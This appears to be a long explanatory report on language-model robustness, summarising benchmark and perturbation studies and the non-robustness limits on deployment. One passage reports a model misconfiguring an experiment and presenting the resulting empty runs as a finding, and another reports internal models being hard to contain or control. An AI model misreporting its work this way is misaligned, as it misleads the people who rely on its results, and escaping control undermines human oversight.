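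*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that accuracy and the share of answers that stayed the same after a paraphrase had a correlation of 0.79 among larger models and −0.51 among smaller ones. Each data point is one model on one dataset, so part of the positive correlation may come from easy datasets, on which models are both accurate and stable.

The most direct recent test is *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), which gave ten leading models 25 tasks from each of two agent benchmarks, then repeated every task with something missing, superfluous or wrong in one of the agent's sources of information. The average model lost 21.8% of its score on APEX-Agents, which consists of banking, consulting and law tasks, and 26.4% on Toolathlon, which tests the use of software tools. The three models that scored highest on a general capability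 index lost less than half as much as the others on average. But the relationship between capability and robustness was weak on both benchmarks and not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only ten models. A model's robustness rank on one benchmark was also almost unrelated to its rank on the other, so robustness may not be a single property in these models.

### How one line can support both views

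People who disagree about rare failures partly disagree about what to measure. Suppose a distribution shift always lowers a model's probit score by 0.5, so that scores before and after the shift fall on a line with a slope of 1.

| Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Share of accuracy lost | Shifted error | Shifted error ÷ ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78.3% | 13.0% | 21.7% | 2.2 |
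| 99% | 96.6% | 2.4% | 3.4% | 3.4 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 4.8 |

People who hold that robustness improves with accuracy can point to the shifted error, which falls by a factor of 45. But ordinary error falls even faster, by a factor of 100, so people who think unusual inputs are a growing share of the problem can cite the last column. Both groups are describing the same three models, all of which have zero effective robustness.

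The same thing happens in real data. Language models read text in pieces called tokens, and *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) splits the text into unusual tokens without changing a letter. On multilingual questions, this lowered the scores of two Qwen3 models by about seven points each. The model with 4 billion parameters lost 14.7% of its original score of 47.6, and the one with 14 billion lost 10.8% of its 65.3, so the larger model looks more robust by that measure. It looks less robust when measured by distance from a perfect score, which grew by about 20% for the larger model and 13% for the smaller one.

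Even if the ratio rises, unusual inputs may not cause most failures. If they make up 2% of traffic, their error rate has to be more than 49 times that of common inputs to do so. At the ratios in the table, they cause about 4%, 6% and 9% of failures. With a slope of 1, the ratio would not reach 49 until the model made fewer than one error per hundred trillion common inputs.

The slope makes a large difference, however, and on real image datasets it is usually below 1. For the new ImageNet test set, Baek and colleagues estimate a slope of 0.946 and an offset of −0.309, which give ratios of 1.8, 2.9 and 4.5 at the same three accuracies, close to those in the example. For one of the new CIFAR-10 test sets, the slope is 0.768 and the offset −0.287, which give ratios of 2.4, 6.7 and 18.5. On that line, the ratio reaches 49 at an ordinary accuracy of about 99.99%. These calculations extend the lines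 beyond the accuracy of most of the models used to fit them, so they are illustrations, not forecasts. None of the language-model studies above estimates the slope for inputs from real deployments, though that estimate would do the most to settle the question.

### The argument from new mathematics

Mathematics provides a different kind of evidence that models can go beyond their training data. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes many short programs and an automatic evaluator runs and scores them. FunSearch found a cap set, a set of grid points with no three on a line, that had 512 points in eight dimensions. The previous record was 496.

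Nobody had known of a cap set that large, so the model could not have copied it from its training data. This is strong evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat what they have seen. It also makes it less plausible that a model can't handle a reworded refund request.

But a search for a cap set needs only one successful attempt, while an agent handling refunds needs to succeed consistently. Evaluators write pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the probability that all of them do. If a model finds a valid solution in 1% of attempts, 500 independent attempts give it a 99.3% chance of finding at least one, and an automatic evaluator or proof checker can discard the failures. The chance that two given attempts both succeed is one in 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues found a similar gap in ordinary agent tasks, where agents that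 could solve a task often did not solve it every time. A customer-service agent usually gets one attempt at each request, and no program can certify that its answer is right.

According to Karpathy, mathematics is also one of the fields that companies now train their models on most intensively, so an open problem may be extremely hard and still be a familiar kind of task. The success therefore transfers best to work where an organisation can also check results easily and reliably, reject bad attempts and try again.

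### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

The most general form of the view is that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable, so there is no need to measure reliability separately. This is true at the limit, because a model that is always right is right on every rare input in the test and on every repetition.

When unusual cases make up a small share of a test, overall accuracy must be very close to 100% to guarantee a low error rate on them. If their share is w and the overall error rate is e, the error rate on the unusual cases can't exceed e/w. With w at 2%, an overall accuracy of 99.9% guarantees that the model fails on no more than 5% of the unusual cases. An accuracy of 99% guarantees only that it fails on no more than half of them, and an accuracy of 90% guarantees nothing. Even a perfect score doesn't limit the error rate on cases that the test leaves out.

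Higher average accuracy also narrows the range of possible reliability over repeated attempts. At 90% average accuracy, a model's chance of succeeding ten times in a row on a randomly chosen task can be anywhere from 35%, if it fails every task one time in ten, to 90%, if it always fails the same tenth of tasks. At 99.9%, the chance must be between 99.0% and 99.9%.

Rabanser and colleagues grant the point only for a perfect model and call it "practically vacuous" for current ones. They note that the same reasoning would make fairness redundant, since a classifier that never errs can't err more often for one group than for another. The scores in the tests by Xu and colleagues are too low for the guarantees above to be useful. The best scores on the unaltered tasks were 34% on Toolathlon and 88% on APEX-Agents. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored the 88%, fell to 47% when the tasks changed, while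 GPT-5.6-Sol started at 85.5% and kept 80.6%.

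## The view that something other than robustness limits deployment

Even the best model failed two-thirds of Toolathlon's ordinary, unaltered tasks, so it has a larger problem than unusual inputs. Some researchers argue from results like this that models still lack the skill needed for valuable work. Others think models could already do much more work than they are given, and that cost, software, law or decisions about safety limit their deployment.

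### Saturated tests and their successors

People who think models are still too weak regard benchmark saturation as a fact about old tests. Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, illustrates the point. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), from the company that makes the coding agent Devin, gives these scores on an older and a newer version:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
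|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |

All six models score within five points of each other on the older version. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, has the highest score on that version, but on the newer version it scores less than half of what GPT-6 Astra does. Someone who saw only the older scores would conclude that the models were about equally skilled and had almost nothing left to learn about such work.

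### Tests built from professional work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often an AI agent can complete a freelance project to a standard a client would accept. It uses 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent receives the original brief and input files, and three people compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if most of them judge that a reasonable client would accept its work and that the work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's.

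The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, although part of that rise may come from better software around the model. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the new model, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The best model still fails on most projects, but its success rate is more than 16 times the best rate in October 2025.

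Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) applies a similar standard to programming. Cognition reports that more than 20 developers spent over 40 hours on each task, using software projects that they maintain. They wrote criteria for whether they would accept a change into the project, and a solution that violates a "blocking" criterion scores zero. Some criteria cover requirements that the instructions don't state. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the program and a neighbouring part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both.

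Fable 5.2 has the highest score Anthropic lists, 49.1%. The score is a weighted total of criteria and gives partly successful solutions some credit, so it doesn't mean developers would accept half of the model's changes. Cognition also sells a coding agent, and outsiders have had limited means of checking its benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a review of the benchmark's previous version, gives the verdict "Not enough info".

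Epoch AI has also tested models on its own employees' work. The first round, in October, covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee. It considers this "still a failed task" because somebody has to find and fix the rest. In November, Hong found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

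The broadest of these tests comes from the University of California, Berkeley. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, worked with more than 250 experts to build 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, largely from projects that the experts had already completed. Programs mark most of the results against an expert's version, and an agent passes only with full credit. On the public tasks, which are about a tenth of the total, the best agent was OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5:

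| Difficulty | Tasks | Passed in full | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Middle | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Hardest | 38 | 0% | 11.2% |
| All (some tasks are in two groups) | | 24.0% | |

No agent passed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks. One of the agents tested, Codex with GPT-5.5, scored 82% on Terminal-Bench. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, which would probably do better.

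All four tests support the claim that models fall short on difficult work. They are weaker evidence about work in general, because their designers chose hard tasks. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, which may be even harder for an agent.

Low scores on difficult tasks matter more if most of the money is in difficult work. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields such as chip design, finance and law. The best model at launch scored 12% on the tasks from those fields in *GDPx*, their benchmark from the analyst firm SemiAnalysis. If they are right about the revenue, an organisation may have little reason to care how a model handles unusual cases until it can handle the usual ones.

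### Lack of skill or failure under shift

A model may score low on an unfamiliar freelance project because it can't do that kind of work at all, or because it can do the work in a familiar form but not with this client's brief, file format or software. Only the second is a lack of robustness.

Mazeika and colleagues describe agents whose floor plans did not match the client's sketches. To find out why, an evaluator could write a second version of the project that requires the same plan but gives the measurements as a typed list. An agent that fails on both versions probably can't draw floor plans well enough, while one that fails only with the sketch can draw the plan, but not from a sketch.

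With many such pairs, the evaluator could divide the failures into two parts. Let F be the success rate on the familiar versions and U the rate on the originals. Then 1 − F is the shortfall in skill, and F − U is the loss under shift. Suppose an agent completes 41% of the original projects:

| Success on familiar versions | Shortfall in skill | Loss under shift |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 55 points | 4 points |
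| 85% | 15 points | 44 points |

The comparison works only if both versions are equally difficult. Human specialists could check this by doing both. If the familiar version takes them half as long, it is also easier. Or the evaluator could keep the original project and add an explanation of the file format, or a worked example for another client. If the agent then succeeds, it probably already had the skill.

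The published scores can't settle the question because they don't come from matched pairs of tests. GPT-5.5 scores 82% on Terminal-Bench and 24.0% on Agents' Last Exam, but distribution shift may not explain the whole gap. Sun and colleagues say the tasks in Agents' Last Exam are also much harder and need longer sessions, even when they compare only tasks that an agent can attempt from the command line.

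Some indirect evidence suggests that missing skill limits deployment. Sun and colleagues classified the failures of one agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.7, and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which they attribute mainly to missing knowledge of the field. Where the agent lacked knowledge of the usual professional software, it tended to write an improvised program instead. In the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, incomplete work in 35.7%, and corrupted files in 17.6%. An odd file format might explain some of the corrupted files, but it is less likely to explain poor-quality work such as childlike drawings.

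In one of Epoch's tests, a model failed even though its input was not obviously unusual. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models. Mollick (2026) likewise writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining gaps in the newest models' abilities are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe.

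Scores on two versions of FrontierCode offer a small check on whether developers merely train models to suit a particular test. Cognition made SWE-2 by further training an existing model, Kimi K3. On FrontierCode 1.1, Kimi K3 scored 44.2% and SWE-2 scored 50.0%, a gain of 5.8 points. On version 2.0, which came out after SWE-2, they scored 17.7% and 23.9%, a gain of 6.2 points. If the extra training had taught the model only habits that raise scores on version 1.1, the gain should have been smaller on version 2.0. This is only one pair of models, and both versions have the same general design, but the result suggests that the training improved a skill that carried over to the new version.

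A missing skill is also hard to distinguish in principle from a failure caused by distribution shift. Sun and colleagues suggest that models do worse in some professions partly because their training contained fewer examples of tool use in those professions, which is what Karpathy would expect. Marcus could cite the same scores as evidence that neural networks generalise poorly, since a person with a model's knowledge of architecture might learn an unfamiliar drawing program in an afternoon. The remedies differ, however, because developers have to teach the model a missing skill, whereas an organisation may be able to convert its files if the model has the skill but can't apply it to a new format.

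### What perfect robustness would change

A perfectly robust model with today's average skill would do every unfamiliar version of a task as well as the familiar one. In the first row of the table, its success rate on freelance projects would rise from 41% to 45%, and few clients would leave it to work alone. In the second row, it would rise to 85%, which would be enough for many more projects. We therefore can't draw a firm conclusion from the relaxation test for this kind of work until somebody measures F.

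Epoch AI has documented one case in which better ordinary performance led directly to deployment. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. It accepts some failures, presumably because a bad chart is easy to spot and redo.

Low average skill is also less of an obstacle when a person checks the result. Suppose a client can pay a freelancer $200 for a project or first spend $27 on an attempt by an agent. (The $27 is close to Fable 5.2's average cost per task on a different benchmark, which O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, puts at $26.54.) If the agent succeeds 41.3% of the time and the client hires the freelancer whenever it fails, the average saving is

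0.413 × $200 − $27 ≈ $56,

before the cost of checking. At the 2.5% success rate of October 2025, the client would have lost $22 per project. Checking could use up much of the saving. The evaluators in the Remote Labor Index needed 11.4 minutes on average, but they had the freelancer's finished version for comparison, and a real client would not.

### Cost and speed

Even a model that never failed would be too expensive for some work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that many tasks "already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2". The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the model cost an average of $26.54 per task and took 45 minutes. A company that gains $5 from answering a customer's question would lose money at that price, however robust the answer. O'Shei adds that the model takes more than four minutes to start responding,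 which is too slow for most live conversations.

At its current price, the model would be too expensive for these uses even if it were perfectly robust, so cost limits its deployment there. But the company could choose a cheaper model, and O'Shei recommends calling on expensive models only when cheaper ones get stuck. If the cheaper model gets stuck mainly on unusual requests, making it more robust would lead to more deployment. Robustness can also cost money, because GPT-5.6-Sol did well in the *CAVEAT* shopping test only when it reasoned at length, which takes more computing.

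Cost is also falling quickly. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. If that rate held for the tasks in the example, a $26.54 task would cost about $2 a year later. Models are getting faster too. On a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and, by OpenAI's estimate, takes about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. Cost and speed can explain why an organisation isn't using a model this year, but they are changing too fast to be a good basis for predicting what will limit deployment in a few years.

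### Software and data

A model needs software that gives it access to files, programs and a record of its earlier steps. Sun and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 in several such systems. It passed 12.8% of the public tasks when run in Droid and 20.4% when run in Cursor, so better software raised the number of completed tasks by more than half. The choice of model mattered more, producing about three times as much variation in scores as the choice of system.

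This is evidence that integration affects performance, but it comes from a benchmark. Surveys of people who deploy agents are a better guide to how often integration stops company projects. The relaxation test is also ambiguous here, because a sufficiently robust model would work equally well in Droid and Cursor. Part of what looks like an integration problem may therefore be sensitivity to unfamiliar tools.

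Poor data can limit deployment more independently of robustness. If the document collection in Pan and colleagues' maintenance example contained no current procedure, even a perfectly robust model couldn't supply one. It could at most detect from the date that the procedure was outdated and decline to answer.

Some organisations also restrict where their data may go. Anthropic keeps data from customers of its Fable models for 30 days by default so that it can monitor for misuse. A company that forbids suppliers from storing its data could not accept those terms, however robust the model was. Anthropic is developing a system that monitors data within the customer's own infrastructure, and meanwhile allows eligible customers to use Fable 5.2 without the 30-day storage.

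### Liability and regulation

Legal liability increases the loss from a failure, so a model must be more accurate before it can be used unattended. Because a more robust model may be able to meet this stricter requirement, liability often makes robustness more important rather than replacing it as the constraint. By contrast, a law that required a person to sign every decision, whatever the model's accuracy, would limit deployment even if the model were robust.

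Government action can stop deployment. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for general use three days earlier. It restored access to both models on 1 July. Lawfare also reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

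For those 19 days, the government's order prevented customers from using the models, and better performance, even on unusual business requests, would not have changed that. If officials were worried that users could get around the models' safeguards, more robust safeguards might have helped, but that kind of robustness is different from doing customers' work reliably.

### Decisions about whether a model is safe to release

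Developers also hold back abilities because they work well enough to be dangerous. According to OpenAI, Astra was the first model to find and combine security flaws in real software by itself (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra crosses a critical cyber line*). OpenAI gave that capability only to selected partners. A model that could break into unfamiliar systems more dependably would be more dangerous, so greater robustness would strengthen the case for restricting it.

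Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. According to Axios, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones that have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. The report is evidence about what staff believe, and neither company has announced that it will keep these models internal permanently. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

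If a developer withholds a model because people may be unable to control it, whether robustness is the constraint depends on what has to be robust. Making the model better at unusual tasks would not reassure anyone who doubts that people can control it. Robust conduct, meaning that the model stays under control in every new situation, would make it easier to release. But a model that escapes control in the developer's own tests is failing under conditions the developer prepared for, so distribution shift can't be the whole explanation.

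## How much models lose when a familiar task is altered

Researchers have run many small versions of the paired test suggested above for freelance projects, mostly with exam questions. They take a question with a known answer, change something that should not matter, and compare the same model's scores on the two versions. The change may be a new name, a paraphrase, a different layout or an irrelevant sentence. Some experiments change the numbers or the answer options, which changes the right answer but not the method for finding it. Others add steps to the reasoning, and their results are harder to interpret because the extra steps also make the question more difficult.

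### GSM-Symbolic and a newer test on the same questions

The best-known of these experiments uses GSM8K, a public set of school math problems that need only basic arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its questions into templates and made 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than on a typical set of variants. The loss was negligible for GPT-4o and larger for several small models, such as Gemma2-9B and Phi-3.5. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. In a separate test, the researchers added a clause that looked relevant but wasn't, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. They suggested that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

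*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) used the same 100 questions with newer models and more kinds of alteration. A language model wrote the alterations, and automatic checks rejected about a fifth of them, leaving 4,473 altered questions. The first row of the table gives ordinary accuracy, and the other rows give accuracy weighted so that heavier alterations count more.

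| Change to the question | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Paraphrase | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Misspellings and other noise | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Layout | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Padding with related material | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
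| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost no more than 2.6 points from any change except conflicting instructions. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, still lost 21 points when the question contained irrelevant sentences. The comparison with 2024 is not exact, because Golsefid kept only sentences that an automatic judge classified as irrelevant, and these may be easier to ignore than clauses that look relevant.

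Conflicting instructions lower every model's performance. They range from mild hints that the model should use a different operation to fake commands from an administrator. Following one isn't always wrong, since a real user who asks for a different calculation may want it.

Golsefid also made 389 questions unanswerable. All four models usually noticed when essential information was missing. When a question rested on an impossible premise, however, the three commercial models objected only 7–8% of the time, with o4-mini doing no better than GPT-4o-mini. Otherwise, they mostly carried out the arithmetic. This is a serious weakness because the user receives a confident number, but it isn't a loss of robustness as defined here, since the right response has changed.

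### Changing only the numbers

*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that works out the calculation behind a question, chooses new numbers, edits the text and recalculates the answer. In one GSM8K question, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, which makes 72 in total. In the altered version, she sells clips to 30 friends in April and a fifth as many in May, which makes 36. The program avoids large numbers, because models make more arithmetic errors with them.

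Barker and colleagues tested three open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. They altered only questions that GPT-OSS, the strongest of the three, had already answered correctly. After automatic checks, they had 732 altered questions from GSM8K, plus 1,597 from MAWPS and 570 from MultiArith, two collections of shorter and more regular problems. On MAWPS and MultiArith, every model answered at least 96.6% of the altered questions correctly. The results on GSM8K were worse:

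| Model | 2,000 original questions | 732 altered questions | Published drop | Drop from the model's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.25% | 87.84% | 12.2 points | 6.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 82.95% | 80.60% | 19.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Gemma4 (31B) | 81.35% | 74.18% | 25.8 points | 7.2 points |

The published drops are too large for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma4, because Barker and colleagues measured them from 100%, and neither model had answered all the original questions correctly. The drops in the last column are probably too small. GPT-OSS had solved the originals of all 732 questions, so those originals are probably easier than the full 2,000, and the models probably scored higher on them than the table's first column shows.

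The published counts put limits on the real loss. GPT-OSS solved 1,885 of the 2,000 original questions and Gemma4 solved 1,627. Gemma4 must therefore have solved between 1,512 and 1,627 of the 1,885 questions that GPT-OSS solved, or 80–86%. The lower figure assumes that Gemma4 also solved all 115 questions that GPT-OSS missed. If the 732 questions are typical of the 1,885, Gemma4 lost between 6 and 12 points when the numbers changed. The same calculation gives DeepSeek-R1 a loss of between 1 and 7 points.

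GPT-OSS had answered every selected question correctly once, but it might not do so again. If it had a 94.25% chance of answering each question correctly, its expected score would fall from 100% to 94.25% on a rerun of the unchanged questions. If it solved the same questions every time, its score would stay at 100%. The loss caused by altering the questions is therefore between about 6 and 12 points, and rerunning the original questions would narrow that range.

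### Removing the right medical answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical test, and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked each question, and the researchers kept the 68 for which this was now the right choice. They then gave six models the original and altered versions.

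| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in points | Published 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 | 2.7–18.9 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 | 10.8–29.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85.3–92.6% | 48.5–61.8% | 26.5–36.8 | 17.6–51.4 (range of all three) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 | 27.0–51.4 |

The table combines three models because the paper's text and its own table match the drops to different models. The published intervals are also approximate. Their limits are all multiples of 1/74, but the test had 68 questions, so the intervals may come from a slightly different set. Even so, the drops are large. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, lost the least.

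Bedi and colleagues conclude that models rely partly on familiar answer patterns and should be used only to support clinicians, under human oversight, until they can handle new cases.

### Unseen combinations and longer chains

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) controlled what the models saw in training, which neither of these experiments did. They trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch on puzzles with strings of letters. One operation shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Another moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write out the intermediate step.

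The models solved 100% of puzzles that used pairs of operations from their training. After training on three of the four possible pairs, they solved 0.01% of puzzles that used the fourth. They often got the intermediate step right and then finished as if solving a more familiar puzzle. Models trained only on four-letter strings solved 100% of four-letter puzzles and none with two, three, five or six letters. Models also failed when the number of steps differed from their training, but Zhao and colleagues graph this result without giving exact figures. They report no confidence intervals, but chance can't explain a fall from 100% to zero.

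Adding about 15 examples per 100,000 largely fixed the failure on unseen pairs, and the models learned the missing pair quickly. This fits Karpathy's view that models are weak where developers haven't supplied examples, while the original failure fits Marcus's view that neural networks can miss a simple rule.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage from distribution shift. If an error costs 1 and a right answer costs 0, then with high probability

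error under shift ≤ training error + 2Δ + a term that shrinks with more training data,

where Δ measures the difference between the two distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. This is a ceiling and not a prediction. Once Δ reaches one half, the ceiling is at least 100%, so it permits any result, including no extra errors at all.

Zhao and colleagues saw similar trends when they fine-tuned two larger models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the puzzles. But even small models don't always collapse completely. In *Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?* (2025), Llama models trained on formal proofs lost accuracy gradually as the proofs grew longer. The 8-billion-parameter version kept reasonable accuracy up to about 13 steps.

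Leading models also do worse on deeper problems. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) gives models logic puzzles with two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-5.5 remained highly accurate up to depth 16. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate up to depth 12, but its accuracy fell sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was close to chance at 22. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) tested six strong models on 30 puzzles at each depth, and all six lost accuracy as depth grew. A model with only 4 billion parameters, trained on such puzzles, still solved 40% at depth 28, and only one of the six matched it.

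Some of this decline would occur even if models weren't brittle. If a model gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others, it completes n steps correctly with probability qⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 85% of 16-step chains but only 28% of 128-step chains. The number of steps can't be the whole problem, though, and the difficulty of each step probably matters more. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) uses simple chains of deductions about random symbols, where each statement leads directly to the next. Most of the open-weight models were perfect or nearly perfect up to 64 steps, and all five instruction-tuned models were still perfect at 128.

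### Whether the drops are chance

With 100 original questions, each one is worth one percentage point. Gemma2-9B's score varied by more than 12 points between sets of GSM-Symbolic variants, all built from the same 100 templates. A gap of a few points between the originals and the variants could therefore be due to chance.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment on 20 of the open-weight models. They allowed for the fact that some templates are harder than others by fitting

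log-odds of a right answer = ease of the template + b × (1 for a variant, 0 for an original).

A negative b means the model does worse on variants. When the equation was refitted 2,000 times on random selections of templates to see how much b varied, only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. For five of those eight, the change was not significant under any of four other ways of writing the worked examples in the prompt. The other 12 models may still have lost a little, because 100 templates are too few to detect a small loss reliably.

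Chance is less likely to explain the later results. With 732 questions, Barker and colleagues' scores on the altered questions have a sampling error of about 2–3 points either way. That is less than the smallest plausible loss for GPT-OSS or Gemma4, though DeepSeek-R1 may have lost nothing. In the medical study, all six drops are statistically significant.

### Whether the altered questions are harder or faulty

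Długosz and colleagues also found that the GSM-Symbolic variants contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep them similar. To adjust for this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, so a question containing 48 and 250 scores 1.68 + 2.40 = 4.08, and included the total in their equation. The loss was then no longer significant for four of the eight models. Phi-2, one of the eight, also stopped losing accuracy when it wrote code for a computer to run instead of doing the arithmetic itself. Weak arithmetic is a defect, but a calculator can fix it, and it doesn't show that a model fails to understand a reworded problem.

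Barker and colleagues avoided large numbers, but their program could make other mistakes, such as changing one mention of a quantity but not another, which would make the question contradict its answer. Their checks kept only 39% of the GSM8K questions, compared with 94% for MAWPS and 96% for MultiArith, and they acknowledge that subtle faults may remain. Models also lost the most on GSM8K, the collection hardest to alter correctly. Faulty questions would produce this pattern, but so would brittleness on longer and more varied problems. Some apparent failures may also be answers that were cut off or that the marking program could not read. GPT-OSS failed on 89 of the altered questions, few enough to check by hand.

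The medical alteration probably makes the questions harder. Normally a model can compare the options and choose the best. With the right option gone, it has to decide that the best remaining one is not good enough. That skill is useful in a clinic, but it differs from recognising the right treatment. As controls, researchers could give both versions to doctors, and replace a *wrong* option with "None of the other answers" to see whether the phrase itself distracts the models. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) likewise recommends having people solve the GSM-Symbolic problems on which every method fails, because those problems may be ambiguous.

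### Whether the models had memorised the originals

A model that saw a question in training may recall the answer and then fail when the question changes. Mirzadeh and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the high scores on the original questions. Memorisation affects deployment differently from brittleness. A brittle model will fail on some reworded customer requests, while a model that has only memorised the test has an inflated published score but may handle all new requests equally well.

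A second set of questions can separate these explanations. Testers would write new questions of equal difficulty, keep them out of every training set, and alter them in the same way as the published ones. Suppose a model then gets these scores:

| Questions | Unaltered | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 96% | 84% | 12 points |
| New and unpublished | 88% | 84% | 4 points |

The model can't have memorised the new questions, so the 4-point drop on them reflects brittleness, or extra difficulty if people also find the altered versions harder. The other 8 points of the 12-point drop on the published questions come from memorisation. Neither Barker and colleagues nor Bedi and colleagues ran this control, so their drops may include some memorisation. Memorisation probably doesn't explain all of Barker and colleagues' results, because MAWPS and MultiArith are also old public collections,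 and changing their numbers lowered scores only slightly.

Researchers can also avoid memorised questions by using unfamiliar rules. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) compares logic problems that use standard operators with ones that use novel operators, at depths of 6 to 10 steps. OpenAI's o3-mini solved every problem with standard operators and at least 99.5% of those with novel ones at each depth. It could not have recalled the answers to the problems with novel operators, so at least on this task it was applying the rules.

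### The loss for 2026 models

Most of these results come from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Długosz and colleagues tested no models above 30 billion parameters, and Bedi and colleagues ran their tests in March and April 2025. Their results are poor evidence about current leading models, though many organisations still use small models because they are cheap.

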